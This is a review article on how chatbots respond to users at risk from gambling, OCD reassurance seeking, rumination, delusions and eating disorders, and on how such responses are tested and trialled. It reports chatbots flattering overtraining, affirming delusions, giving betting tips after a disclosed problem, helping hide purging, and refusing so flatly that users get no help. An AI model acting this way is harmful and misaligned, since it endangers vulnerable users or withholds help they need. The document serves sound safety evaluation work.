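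A CNET reporter asked ChatGPT and Gemini for betting advice, then asked a question that mentioned a gambling problem, and then asked for betting advice again. Both chatbots gave tips without referring to the problem, according to Freeman News' *I Asked AI Chatbots About Problem Gambling* (2025). Yumei He, who studies management science at Tulane University, thinks the repeated requests for tips outweighed the single mention of a problem. If so, chatbots could overlook a gambling problem mentioned by someone who talks about betting every day. But this was an informal test of two products, and this explanation was untested.

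In *Can Large Language Models address problem gambling?*, 23 treatment professionals compared replies from GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 to nine prompts based on a standard questionnaire for problem gambling. They preferred Llama's reply on seven of the nine. They also found weaknesses in the replies, including language that encouraged people to keep gambling. Their preferences don't show how many replies were safe, because they were choosing the better of two.

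### Exercise

Excessive exercise is often part of an eating disorder, so some of the evidence on eating disorders also covers exercise, including the Character.AI coaches and the clinicians' warnings about rigid rules. This evidence consists of examples and clinical opinion, so it can't be used to estimate how often harm occurs.

Misplaced praise is probably at its worst with exercise, because people often mention overtraining with pride and most fitness apps are designed to reward persistence. Even when a user tells the chatbot about overtraining, it responds as if this were good news.

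### Reassurance in obsessive-compulsive disorder

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) have intrusive fears, or obsessions, and perform compulsions to relieve them. Asking for reassurance can be a compulsion. Suppose a man feels a bump while driving and fears he hit a cyclist. He describes it to a chatbot, which says it was almost certainly a pothole. He feels better for an hour, then wonders whether he described the bump properly and asks again.

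The chatbot's answers may all be correct and still make him worse. *The role of reassurance seeking in obsessive compulsive disorder* explains that the relief is temporary and that reassurance stops people from finding out that what they fear would not have happened. Reassurance also passes some of the responsibility to whoever gives the answer. The relief acts as negative reinforcement, which makes the man more likely to ask again. He can keep asking a chatbot after his friends would have tired of the question.

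The evidence that this happens with chatbots comes largely from users' own accounts. *Reassurance Robots* (2026) examined online posts by people with OCD. One person wrote that using ChatGPT felt like an addiction, and that a web search also gave reassurance but didn't "get into the specifics" as ChatGPT did. Another said that ChatGPT had stopped answering their reassurance questions, and a third said that it had encouraged them to carry out compulsions. Many other posts warned people not to use chatbots for reassurance. The posts show that the pattern exists and that chatbots respond to it inconsistently, but they don't show how common it is, because people who post about a problem are not a representative sample.

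The same mechanism should apply wherever someone else's answer relieves the distress. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* gives the example of body dysmorphic disorder, a preoccupation with supposed flaws in one's appearance. People with it can upload photographs and ask a chatbot to judge their appearance as often as they like. The paper predicts a weaker effect in compulsive hair-pulling, where the relief comes mainly from the pulling itself.

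### Low mood and rumination

Rumination means repeatedly going over the same distress and its possible causes without deciding or doing anything about it. It tends to prolong low mood. A supportive chatbot could encourage it, because each reflection or open question invites the user to say more about the problem. Techniques that help an undecided person think about exercise could keep a depressed person at home thinking about a failed relationship. *Understanding or undermining?* (2026) suggests that chatbots might also reinforce social withdrawal and distorted thinking, and delay people from seeking help. These arguments are plausible, but they come from theory and early research and don't show how often these harms occur.

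Surveys link chatbots with low mood, but they don't show that chatbots cause it. *Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* reviews several. Chinese university students who used chatbots reported more depression than those who did not. Young adults who used generative AI for emotional support were more depressed and anxious, while those who used it for learning were less so. One study followed Chinese adolescents over time and found that anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. The link may exist because unhappy people turn to chatbots more. The adolescent study is the best of these for judging causation, but it measured dependence in general and could have missed harm to a minority who use chatbots to ruminate.

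### Delusional beliefs

A delusion is a false belief held firmly despite strong evidence against it. Agreement can strengthen such a belief even in someone who reasons well from what they hear. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1% chance that strangers are sending her coded messages, and assumes that a chatbot is twice as likely to support this belief if it is true. If she treats each supportive reply as new evidence, she would put the chance at about 24% after five replies and about 91% after ten. Her arithmetic is correct, but the chatbot would have agreed with her whether or not the belief was true, so its replies were not evidence.

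*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) studies this process in a formal model. Forcing the chatbot to be factual reduced the spiralling but did not end it. A chatbot that says only true things can still leave out facts that count against the user's belief.

Early tests used invented conversations. *The Psychogenic Machine* (2025), for example, took models through 16 scripted cases in which a delusion grew over 12 turns. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) used real conversations from 18 people who reported psychological harm linked to their chatbot use, such as delusional thinking. The researchers selected 589 stretches of conversation, most about 20 messages long, and had newer models reply to each of the user's messages. Another model checked the replies for 16 kinds of behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion or discouraging self-harm.

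GPT-4o showed delusion-related behaviour in about 50% of these checks, GPT-5.4 in 16% and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 64%. In the original transcripts, which came mostly from GPT-4o, the figure was 86%. Most of the gap between 86% and 50% probably arose because the researchers had looked for stretches where the chatbot behaved badly, so the fall from 50% to 16% is a fairer measure of OpenAI's progress. Newer and larger models weren't always better. Claude Opus 4.7 expressed closeness to the user or showed similar relationship-related behaviour in 27% of checks, about twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

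Longer conversations made the replies worse. When the researchers added 350 earlier messages, failures to discourage self-harm in a user with suicidal thoughts rose from 30% to 41%. These percentages come from conversations that had already gone wrong, and the judging model's ratings matched human reviewers' only 78% of the time. Users never saw the new replies, so the test can't show whether a better early answer would have kept the conversations from going wrong.

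Clinical records contain cases of harm but don't show how common it is, because they include only what patients mention and clinicians write down. *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) reports that an analysis of thousands of patients' health records found cases in which chatbots had reinforced false beliefs, encouraged self-harm or made eating disorders worse. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, the doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors, not the main cause. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of patients' use of language models, concludes that such evidence cannot establish that chatbots cause or worsen psychosis.

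### How the behaviours compare

The table compares the behaviours by what the user reveals, how much the safe answer depends on the person, and how quickly harm occurs. Most of its entries are judgements based on the cases and mechanisms above, not measurements.

| Behaviour | Does the user reveal the risk? | Does the safe answer differ between users? | When does harm come? | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
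| Alcohol and drugs | Often, by naming the drug | Yes, with dependence and goals | At once in an overdose, slowly in addiction | Small tests and one documented death |
| Medication | Partly; the drug but perhaps not the full history | Yes, greatly | Within days for some drugs | One benchmark on refusal; only cases on encouragement to stop |
| Gambling | Sometimes, through the kind of site requested | Yes | In one night or over months | Tests with chosen prompts |
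| Exercise | Often, but as an achievement | Yes, with injury or illness | Usually builds up | Examples and clinical opinion |
| Reassurance in OCD | Rarely in a single question | Yes | Builds up | Users' posts and theory |
| Low mood and rumination | Often | To some extent | Builds up | Surveys that can't show cause |
| Delusional beliefs | Yes, but as fact | Little; agreement is rarely safe | Usually builds up | Transcripts from 18 people, and cases |

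Missing information about the user explains less of the harm here than it does with diet advice. Nelson named his drugs, Glow's testers described their drinking, and people with delusions usually state them. The chatbots were given these warning signs and responded badly to them.

Reassurance is the hardest case to detect, because each answer may be correct, kind and suitable for most people who ask the same question. A reviewer who read the driver's conversation one reply at a time would find nothing wrong, and would see the harm only by counting how often the driver had asked.

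## How often do chatbots respond harmfully, and how well can that be measured?

Nobody knows how often chatbots respond harmfully to people who ask about food, exercise or mood in everyday use. Researchers can't read most of those conversations, so they write or collect test messages, send them to a model and judge the replies. The results vary widely. Within a single study of eating disorders, the share of replies that a clinician judged unsafe ranged from 0% to 91%, depending on the model and the kind of message.

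### What three models did with 11,712 prompts

In that study, *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci and colleagues built 11,712 prompts by combining statements about the user with requests. In the neutral statements, the user wanted to eat well or lose weight. In the risky ones, the user disclosed an eating disorder, claimed a doctor's authority or asked on behalf of a friend. Ordinary requests included asking for a day's meal plan or whether the user could eat butter. Risky requests asked for a meal plan with a very low calorie limit, or for permission to eat things that aren't food, such as paper, a behaviour that sometimes accompanies severe food restriction.

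The openly available models Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 answered every prompt. All three are small and date from 2024, so their results don't show how today's leading assistants behave.

The researchers wrote software to sort the replies by whether the model refused. In a full refusal, the model declines and gives no usable advice, though it may direct the user to a doctor or a helpline. The table gives the share of full refusals.

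| Statement about the user | Request | Qwen 2.5 | Gemma 2 | Llama 3.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | Ordinary | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Neutral | Risky | 0% | 2% | 16% |
| Risky | Ordinary | 46% | 94% | 46% |
| Risky | Risky | 70% | 83% | 97% |

All three models refused far more often when the statement was risky, but none refused every time. Gemma's refusals depended mainly on the statement, while Llama refused most often when both parts were risky.

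The second row overstates the problem. Ten of its eleven risky requests were about eating things that aren't food, and the software counted a direct answer as compliance, even if the answer was simply not to eat paper. The same rule may explain why Gemma seemed to refuse less often when requests became riskier.

Qwen's refusal rate depended heavily on the type of request. It refused 59% of questions about whether the user could eat something, but only 4% of requests for meal plans and recommendations. A user who said she had anorexia was therefore more likely to get a full day's meal plan than an answer about whether she could eat butter.

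This difference also undermines Pucci and colleagues' conclusion that false claims of medical authority made Qwen much more compliant. Qwen refused only 6% of prompts with such a claim, compared with 52% of prompts without one, but every prompt with a claim asked for a meal plan or a recommendation, which Qwen nearly always supplied anyway. Gemma and Llama refused more often when the user claimed a doctor's authority.

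The comparisons by gender are fairer because the prompts were otherwise identical. Llama fully refused 67% of prompts from users who called themselves men, 57% from women and 47% from nonbinary people. It also refused 82% of prompts that used the term "anorexia nervosa" but 73% of those that used only "anorexia", although both names refer to the same illness. It refused 41% of prompts about binge eating disorder.

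### Partial refusals

A partial refusal warns the user, then gives the risky advice anyway. In one example, a user said they had anorexia and asked for a day's meal plan. The model expressed sympathy and recommended a specialist dietitian, then wrote out a menu from breakfast to afternoon snack.

The software classed 0.24% of replies in the full set as partial refusals, but this figure leaves out many replies that combined a caution with advice. The software counted a reply as a partial refusal only if it began by declining or hedging and then changed course. If a model answered directly and advised the user to see a professional, the software counted this as no refusal. In a smaller sample that people labelled by hand, 10 of 268 replies (nearly 4%) were partial refusals.

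A test's result can change considerably depending on whether partial refusals count as safe. A test that looks only for a warning or a referral would pass the reply to the user with anorexia. The clinician in Pucci and colleagues' study counted a reply as unsafe if its advice could plausibly sustain disordered eating, even if it included disclaimers. Wang and colleagues used a similar rule when they tested newer models.

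### Checking the safety figures

One clinician, a co-author of the study, judged the safety of the 268 labelled replies. Pucci and colleagues report that only 44.7% of them were safe, but according to their tables, this percentage applies to the 208 replies that gave advice, of which 93 were safe. The other 60 were full refusals, all judged safe. In total, 153 of the 268 replies were safe, or 57%.

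Even the 57% figure depends on which replies the researchers chose to label. The labelled sample contained 45 of Qwen's replies to prompts with risky statements, and none was a refusal. In the full set, Qwen refused about half or more of such prompts, so a random draw of 45 would almost certainly have included some refusals. The difference may be because the sample contained a larger share of meal-plan requests. If the clinician's ratings held for the full set, where 64% of replies were full refusals, about 80% of all replies would be safe.

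But the full set isn't typical of what people ask either. About 93% of its prompts mentioned an eating disorder, so the models refused more often than they would with ordinary users. The 45%, 57% and 80% figures come from three different mixtures of replies from the same models, and none is an estimate of how often people with eating disorders get unsafe advice.

The summary also understates the worst result. It reports that unsafe replies reached 68.2% in risky contexts, but the clinician judged 21 of Qwen's 23 replies (91%) unsafe when a risky statement came with an ordinary request. This fits the idea that models do worst when the same reply would be harmless to someone else.

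When both parts of the prompt were neutral, the clinician judged as unsafe about 30% of Gemma's and Llama's replies and 4% of Qwen's. These percentages come from 23 replies per model. Seven unsafe replies out of 23 are compatible with a true rate from about 16% to 51%.

Pucci and colleagues also measured "food noise". Doctors use the term for persistent, unwanted thoughts about food, but here it means language in a chatbot's reply that might encourage such thoughts. The researchers listed words connected with dieting and restriction, and found them in nearly all replies that complied with a request. The list includes "vegetables", "eggs", "fresh" and "baked", and such words are hard to avoid when suggesting a meal, so the result is less alarming than it sounds. The measure is more informative when it picks up calorie counts that the user didn't request.

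### Newer models rarely refuse

In a 2026 experiment with openly available models, Wang and colleagues found that only 0.04% of replies were refusals. The figure is so low partly because they counted only flat refusals that didn't engage with the user's request. Still, researchers would learn almost nothing about these models by counting refusals, so graders have to judge what the replies contain.

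GLM scored 83% for safety, Gemma 80% and Qwen 68% with a user profile. Their scores were six to eight points lower without one. GLM is about 25 times as large as Gemma but scored only three points higher, so model size predicted safety poorly here.

These scores are easy to misread as the share of safe replies. A reply that encouraged a dangerous diet but was low-risk in the other six categories would score 12 out of 14, or 86%, which is higher than any of the three models' averages. A model can therefore have a fairly high average even if many of its replies contain one serious fault.

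Yim and colleagues had versions of GPT, Gemini, Llama and Mistral each reply as a peer supporter to 3,634 posts from eating disorder communities on Reddit. Clinicians reviewed 100 of the AI replies and found that all four models had produced some harmful content, such as encouragement of disordered behaviour or a bias in favour of weight loss. The clinicians reviewed only the AI replies, so the study can't show whether Reddit users had given safer advice.

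Mpathic tested six commercial models on suicide risk, eating disorders and misinformation, and clinicians scored the replies. The models did worst on eating disorders. According to GeekWire, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest rates of harmful behaviour in that area. GPT-5.2 did well on supportive behaviour but was also the most likely to give harmful or risky information. Both models now have successors.

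Two of the failures were serious. When a user mentioned a clear sign of an eating disorder in passing, one model called it a "smart mom move". Another gave detailed help with hiding purging. The models in Wang and colleagues' study did best at refusing that kind of help, so a good average in a category doesn't rule out a dangerous reply. mpathic's announcement, *New AI Benchmarking Reveals Leading AI Chatbots* (2026), compares the models without giving failure rates, so it shows where they were weak but not how often a user would get such a reply.

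These results differ sharply from those of the test in *Benchmarking Generative Artificial Intelligence Against Human Judgment in Eating Disorder Case Recognition*, where ChatGPT-5.4 recognised a restrictive eating disorder from a written description. It recommended specialised treatment every time, while at most 35% of clinicians had done so in the earlier research used for comparison. It also identified binge eating disorder from a second description in all 20 attempts, compared with 59% of members of the public.

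Twenty correct answers out of 20 are still compatible with a failure rate of up to about 14%. Because all 20 answers were to the same description, they show how consistently ChatGPT handled it rather than how well it would handle 20 different people. The study measured recognition and treatment advice, so it doesn't contradict the poor results on diet requests.

### Tests with teenage users

In *How do Artificial Intelligence chatbots respond to questions from adolescent personas*, Sheen, Mullarkey and colleagues (2025) invented ten personas aged 10 to 15. Some were curious about weight or dieting, and some were worried about their bodies. Two, who showed signs of an eating disorder, had been told they were underweight but wanted to lose weight quickly and in secret. The researchers put each persona's script once to ChatGPT 3.5 and once to an early version of Claude.

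Both chatbots discouraged drastic dieting and told the children to talk to adults they trusted or to health professionals. But they rarely asked for more information before giving advice, and they often presented weight control as part of being healthy. Some of their eating advice encouraged restriction. The researchers ran the scripts in December 2023 and January 2024, so the results describe the chatbots as they were then. They analysed themes in 20 conversations and did not estimate how often harmful replies occur.

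The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, ran the test in which researchers posed as 13-year-olds and ChatGPT often gave a warning followed by a detailed plan. CCDH's *Fake Friend* (2025) covers eating disorders, self-harm, suicide and substance abuse. The group later sent 120 prompts on these subjects to both GPT-5 and its predecessor, GPT-4o. According to DIGIT, CCDH counted 63 harmful replies from GPT-5 (53%) and 52 from GPT-4o (43%), and accused OpenAI of "trading safety for engagement".

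The evidence doesn't fully support the accusation. A gap of 11 replies out of 120 could easily arise by chance, and the totals combine four subjects, so they don't show whether GPT-5 was worse on eating disorders. The high rate of harmful replies to prompts about dangerous subjects is still worrying, but teenagers in general would not encounter harmful replies at that rate.

Common Sense Media (2025), which advises families about media and technology, worked with Stanford's Brainstorm laboratory to test ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Meta AI. It found that the chatbots had become significantly better at responding to suicidal thoughts but consistently missed warning signs of other conditions, including eating disorders. Mpathic found a similar gap using scenarios involving adults, so the weakness probably isn't specific to either test.

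Broader safety scores for children can hide this gap. KORA's *We Tested 32 AI Models for Child Safety* reports that models failed in nearly half of its scenarios on average. Median scores ranged from 75% for Anthropic's models to 13% for Mistral's. But KORA's *Risk taxonomy* puts eating disorders in one category with suicide and self-injury, so even that category's score can't show how a model handles dieting. apgard ai's *Introducing the apgard Benchmark for Youth Mental Wellbeing* describes a newer test, built on KORA's tools, that separates some of these risks, and gives the example of a teenager who wants help disguising restrictive eating.

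### What the companies test

AI companies publish some of their own test results in system cards, documents that accompany a model's release. Anthropic added a separate test for disordered eating in April 2026, in the card for Claude Mythos Preview. According to *Section 8*, an online summary of the card, the model gave harmless replies about as often as earlier models and wrongly refused 0.01% of harmless requests.

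The second figure matters because a model could avoid giving harmful diet advice by refusing to discuss food at all, which Mythos Preview evidently didn't do. But a comparison with earlier models shows only that safety had not changed much, and the results of such a test depend on which requests the company treats as harmful.

Anthropic has kept the test since then. Its system card for Claude Opus 4.8 has about one page on disordered eating and about three on suicide and self-harm. In July's card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic reported high rates of harmless replies to single harmful requests. It also noted that replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than desirable where the aim was harm reduction. That finding covers many subjects, but extra detail is particularly risky with eating disorders because users may turn it into rules.

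OpenAI defines mental health more narrowly in its published tests. Its system card for GPT-5.1, from late 2025, describes a mental health test covering signs of delusions, psychosis and mania, and another test covering emotional dependence on ChatGPT. Neither description mentions eating disorders. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT responses in sensitive conversations*, its plan for improving replies to people in distress, likewise prioritizes delusions, mania, self-harm and suicide.

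OpenAI's main measure is the share of replies that are "not unsafe". In an addendum to the GPT-5 system card, the company explained that AI models grade each reply by checking whether it contains anything the relevant company policy disallows. If the policy allows ordinary diet plans, such a plan would pass even when the user's earlier messages suggested anorexia. OpenAI also draws its test conversations from difficult examples of real use, so the results don't show how often an average user gets an unsafe reply.

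Company tests have an advantage over most outside research because companies can test the product people actually use. An assistant's app usually gives the model standing instructions that an outside researcher may not have. Anthropic found that the safety instructions given to Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on its website improved how they handled harmful requests. Tests run without such instructions may therefore make the consumer app look more dangerous than it is, though they may accurately describe other companies' products that run on the same model without the instructions.

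### Invented users

Most users in chatbot safety tests are invented. A message such as "I have anorexia. Can I eat butter?" suits an experiment because researchers can replace "anorexia" with "bulimia" and leave everything else unchanged. A real person might write three paragraphs about her day and never name the illness. Naming it makes the danger easier to recognise, so tests that use such explicit messages may overestimate how safe chatbots are.

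Prompts taken from real posts are less artificial. Wang and colleagues used questions from an eating disorder forum, and Yim and colleagues used Reddit posts. But the people who wrote these posts were addressing others who shared their experience, and might have put things differently to a chatbot.

Both sources also overrepresent people at risk, which is sensible for finding faults but not for estimating how common they are. As an invented example, suppose a chatbot replies harmfully to 30% of diet questions from people with an eating disorder and 1% of those from everyone else. If 2% of the questions come from people with a disorder, the overall rate is about 1.6%. A researcher who tested only messages from people with a disorder would correctly report 30%, and a company that sampled all diet questions would correctly report about 1.6%.

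### Single messages

Most of these tests assess the reply to a single message. Evaluators could test longer conversations by having another model play the user, but when Wang and colleagues piloted this, the simulated users steered conversations away from the original question. The researchers therefore could not tell whether a change in the replies came from the user's profile or from the new subject.

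*Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues, 2025) avoided this by using user messages written beforehand. It started from 18 reported cases of harm linked to chatbots, three involving anorexia. GPT-5 turned these into 2,160 scenarios and wrote messages in which each imaginary user became steadily more ill. Four models replied to the messages in order, and a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, judged whether each reply made harm more or less likely.

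In the anorexia scenarios, 90% of GPT-5's replies made harm less likely, compared with 81% for Gemma 3 and 62% for Llama 4 Maverick. Across all six conditions in the study, the share of GPT-5's replies that made harm less likely rose from 76% in the first stage of illness to 93% in the fourth. The lower share in early stages is consistent with Mpathic's finding that models miss subtle signs.

The fixed messages made the models easy to compare, but no reply could affect the user. A user became just as ill after excellent early advice as after terrible advice. The judge also graded each reply without the earlier conversation, so it could not detect a chatbot giving the same harmless-looking reassurance ten times. GPT-5 may also have had an advantage, because it wrote the users' messages and a related model graded the replies.

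Mpathic instead had clinicians play the users, so that they could react to what the chatbot wrote. But people can hold and grade far fewer conversations than software can. Mpathic's suicide test, for example, consisted of 300 role plays of 10 to 15 turns each, according to Axios. Danielle Schlosser, a psychologist who co-founded the company, told Axios that chatbots' advice tends to get worse in long conversations, which is a reason to doubt reassuring results from tests that use single messages.

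Small tests can also miss rare failures, because a chatbot may answer the same message differently each time. If a model gave a dangerous reply once in 1,000 attempts, there would be about a 90% chance that a test of 100 replies included no dangerous ones. If real users sent a million such messages, the model would give about 1,000 dangerous replies.

### Disagreement about what is harmful

AI judges make large tests affordable, but they may be too lenient. Wang and colleagues had a person with clinical expertise in eating disorders grade replies to 30 of their questions. The AI judge gave the same grade as this expert in 74% of cases, rated the risk lower in 18% and rated it higher in 7%. On help with concealment, it rated the risk lower in 25%. If other experts graded the same way as this one, the published safety scores would be too high.

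Some agreement would occur even if both graders guessed, and researchers use a statistic called Cohen's kappa to allow for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Wang and colleagues used a version in which confusing high risk with low counts four times as much as confusing high with medium. They got 0.77 overall, which is usually considered substantial, but only 0.54 for replies that perpetuated narrow views of eating disorders.

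The comparison between the AI judge and the clinician wasn't entirely fair, because the AI judge was given the user's question and the clinician saw only the reply. A general exercise plan might look risky to someone who knows only that the study is about eating disorders, and more or less risky once they read the question. The study also used only one clinician, so it couldn't measure how much two experts would disagree.

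Pucci and colleagues' safety ratings have the same weakness because they came from one person. The kappa of 1.00 in their paper is for a different task, sorting replies by type of refusal, and they calculated it after the two annotators had resolved their differences.

Adding more raters would not settle which criteria they should use. Pucci and colleagues' clinician could judge an ordinary meal plan unsafe even when the user had mentioned no illness, because its language might harm a vulnerable reader. Wang and colleagues' instructions classed general diet figures as a medium risk in that situation. The same reply could therefore count as unsafe in one study and earn half marks in the other, even if both graders applied their criteria correctly.

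Audits of health misinformation use another standard. Researchers at the Lundquist Institute in California put health questions to five chatbots and judged whether the answers were accurate and complete. HealthDay (2026) reports that they found nearly half of the answers problematic, including 19.6% highly problematic. They chose subjects prone to misinformation and worded the questions as people who believed it might, so this isn't the error rate for health questions in general. It also doesn't apply to eating disorders, where an accurate answer may still do harm.

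### Replies and injuries

All of these tests count replies, but a harmful reply injures someone only if they read it, believe it and act on it. The number of injuries depends on how many relevant conversations take place, what share of them contain a harmful reply, and how often such a reply leads to injury. The tests estimate only the share, and mostly for users and messages that researchers chose. No study described here measures how often people who receive a harmful reply go on to eat less, exercise while injured or relapse.

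A higher count of harmful replies therefore doesn't always mean more injuries. One model might often mention calories to people who ignore the information, while another might rarely help anyone hide an illness but delay treatment by months when it does. Mpathic gives more weight to high-risk scenarios for this reason. The weights are based on clinicians' judgement of how dangerous a situation is, not on records of what happened to users.

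Counting bad replies also misses the harm of getting no help. *Exploring Chatgpt as a digital social support tool for bulimia nervosa* found that ChatGPT gave good information but limited practical support. Such a reply could pass a safety test and still leave someone without the help they need. The same is true of the 60 full refusals that Pucci and colleagues' clinician judged safe. The experts they consulted doubted that sending people to official resources would be enough, especially for isolated users seeking validation. A woman with anorexia who asks whether she can eat butter and gets only a helpline number may well decide not to eat it.

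## Do these chatbots help people, and would trials detect harm?

In trials, researchers follow people who use a chatbot and measure what changes, so trials can show effects on users that tests of the chatbot's replies can't. Trials have found that some purpose-built chatbots help people, at least for a while. But most trials were too small or too short to detect uncommon harms, and researchers often left out the people at greatest risk.

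### The general record

The broadest evidence comes from *The Development and Use of AI Chatbots for Health Behavior Change*, a 2026 review by Fu, Burns and colleagues that covers 43 studies of text chatbots. The chatbots dealt with exercise, diet, sleep, weight, sitting, stress, smoking and alcohol. Thirty-three studies measured changes in these outcomes, making 120 comparisons. People improved in 98 comparisons (82%). In 43 comparisons (36%), the improvement was moderate or larger, which usually meant more than half a standard deviation.

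If chatbots had no effect and the results varied at random, about 60 of the 120 comparisons would show an improvement. In fact 98 did, but that count overstates the evidence that chatbots help. It includes improvements that could be due to chance, and several comparisons often come from the same study. Only 14 of the 43 studies were randomised trials. Many of the others measured people before and after they used a chatbot, and people who volunteer for an exercise programme may well exercise more whatever it contains.

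The results also vary by habit. Most of the positive findings concern exercise, smoking, stress and diet. Weight hardly changed. One study of middle-aged and older adults found a loss of 0.07 standard deviations after 12 weeks, and two others found no significant change in body mass index. The single study on alcohol found fewer symptoms of alcohol use disorder but was not a randomised trial.

Only five studies checked whether the benefits lasted after the programme ended. The longest-lasting improvement, over a year, was in users of a smoking app who also saw doctors, but that study had no comparison group. In two trials, adding a chatbot to therapy reduced stress more than therapy alone, but the reduction did not consistently last through the following 12 weeks. The benefit of Tessa's original programme also shrank over time.

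Fu and colleagues' search ended in March 2024, so their review provides little evidence about today's generative agents. More than half of the chatbots they reviewed ran on ready-made platforms such as Google Dialogflow and IBM Watson, which mostly sort messages into categories. Another 2026 review, *Behavior Change Content and Implementation of Large Language Model–Driven Conversational Agents* by Zhao, Guo and colleagues, found 38 studies of LLM chatbots for conditions such as diabetes, heart disease and obesity. Half of the studies were technical evaluations. Users generally found the chatbots helpful and easy to use, but few studies measured behaviour or health, and those that did were usually pilots, short studies or single cases.

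### An automated coach and human coaches

The strongest piece of evidence for automated coaching is a year-long trial in JAMA, *An AI-Powered Lifestyle Intervention vs Human Coaching in the Diabetes Prevention Program* (2025). Mathioudakis, Lalani and colleagues recruited 368 overweight adults with prediabetes (blood sugar above normal but below the threshold for diabetes). They referred half to Sweetch, an app that came with a wireless scale, and half to a group programme taught by human coaches over video.

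To reach the trial's goal, participants had to stay out of the diabetic range and do at least one of three things: lose 5% of their weight, lose 4% and exercise for 150 minutes a week, or lower their HbA1c, a measure of average blood sugar over recent months, by 0.2 percentage points. According to the review *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare*, 31.7% of the app group reached the goal, compared with 31.9% of the other group.

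This non-inferiority trial tested whether the app was worse than the human programme by more than a planned margin of 15 percentage points. The results ruled out a gap of more than about 8 points, so the app could still be somewhat worse than human coaching. Another review, *AI-Driven Lifestyle Interventions for Reducing Diabetes Risk*, reports that 16.9% of the app group lost at least 5% of their weight, compared with 20.0% of the human programme group, a difference that could be due to chance.

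The trial had no untreated group, so it can't show how many people would have reached the goal on their own. The argument that the app works at all depends on older trials of human-led programmes. In the trial's protocol, *Effectiveness of artificial intelligence vs. human coaching in diabetes prevention* (2024), Abusamaan, Ballreich and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which such programmes cut new cases of diabetes by 41%. But those results may not fully apply to the trial's human-led group, because only half of that group completed the programme, compared with 64% of the app group.

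Still, most people with prediabetes do not have a coach. Abusamaan and colleagues count one recognised programme for every 45,000 affected adults in the United States, and report that only 2.4% of eligible adults take part. People also started sooner with the app, after about 11 days compared with 26 with a coach. Even if an app were slightly worse than a good coach, it could do far more good by reaching people who would otherwise get nothing. Anyone who argues for withholding automated coaching because of its risks also has to consider the diabetes it might prevent.

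The trial supports automated coaching in general, but it provides little evidence about chatbots, because Sweetch used no LLM and did not hold conversations. It sent notifications and learned from each user's behaviour which ones to send and when. It could not have flattered a user over a long conversation, as an LLM can. *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* nevertheless lists it under "Conversational/adaptive AI", so a reader could easily mistake the result for evidence about chatbots.

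### Two scripted chatbots for eating disorders

ED ESSI is a scripted chatbot for people waiting for eating disorder treatment. It leads them through a single session of about 30 minutes on the effects of starvation, the cycle that keeps an eating disorder going, and regular eating. Sharp and colleagues randomly assigned 60 people on waiting lists at Australian clinics to use the chatbot or to read information sheets that covered the same subjects and took about as long. This comparison is stricter than one with a waiting list alone because both groups got the same basic information.

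The researchers measured symptoms with a questionnaire scored from 0 to 6, on which higher scores are worse.

| Group | Start | One month | Three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| ED ESSI | 4.0 | 3.5 | 3.1 |
| Information sheets | 4.0 | 3.9 | 3.7 |

The one-month scores are the better evidence that the chatbot itself helped, because about half of each group had started treatment by then. By three months, 28 of the 30 people in the chatbot group had started, compared with 21 of the 30 in the information group, so treatment may explain part of the later difference in scores. Getting more people into treatment would be valuable in itself, but if one fewer person in the chatbot group had started, the difference in uptake would no longer have been statistically significant. All nine people in the information group who did not start treatment cited money, and four also doubted that they could recover.

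Participants knew which group they were in, which may have affected their answers. The paper's summary also reports that ED ESSI reduced depression more than the information sheets did, but the full results show no significant difference between the groups. The trial was small, with 30 people in each group, but it is a promising start. Because ED ESSI is scripted, the trial can't show that a generative agent would be safe for the same patients.

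JEM, another scripted chatbot, teaches people about eating disorders and offers short exercises for coping with difficult thoughts. Its developers released it in Australia without first running a randomised trial, because demand for support was high during the pandemic. Sharp, Marini and colleagues (2026), in *Body Image and Eating Disorder Education Chatbot, JEM, in Australia and Canada*, surveyed people who used it during its first six months in each country. The 230 who completed the main survey gave it average satisfaction scores of 76 out of 100 in Australia and 79 in Canada. More than half used it because they thought they might have an eating disorder, and about two-thirds intended to seek further support.

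Some users also rated their mood immediately before and after an exercise. The largest change was in an exercise on managing emotions, where the average depression rating fell from about 49 to 33 out of 100. There was no comparison group, so people may have felt better just from taking a few minutes to do something calming. The ratings also can't show whether the improvement lasted or whether anyone's eating changed.

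### Following advice from GPT-4o

The largest of these trials, reported in *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (2025), tested GPT-4o, a general-purpose model. Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, most of them at the UK government's AI Security Institute, had 2,302 British adults talk to it for 20 minutes. Eight of the nine groups discussed a personal matter about health, work or relationships, and the ninth talked about a hobby or interest.

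Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal matter said they had followed the model's advice, compared with 59.5% of the hobby group. People were about as willing to follow advice with serious consequences as trivial advice. Giving the model personal information about the user raised the share who followed its advice from 73.6% to 77.7%. These figures are self-reported and may be too high.

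The advice did not produce a lasting gain in wellbeing. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal matter felt slightly worse than those who had talked about hobbies, and by the follow-up the two groups felt about the same. This is a reason to doubt that people benefit from a chatbot's advice just because they act on it. The advice may still have been useful, since one short conversation may be too little to change anyone's wellbeing, and advice about a job application could help without making the person happier.

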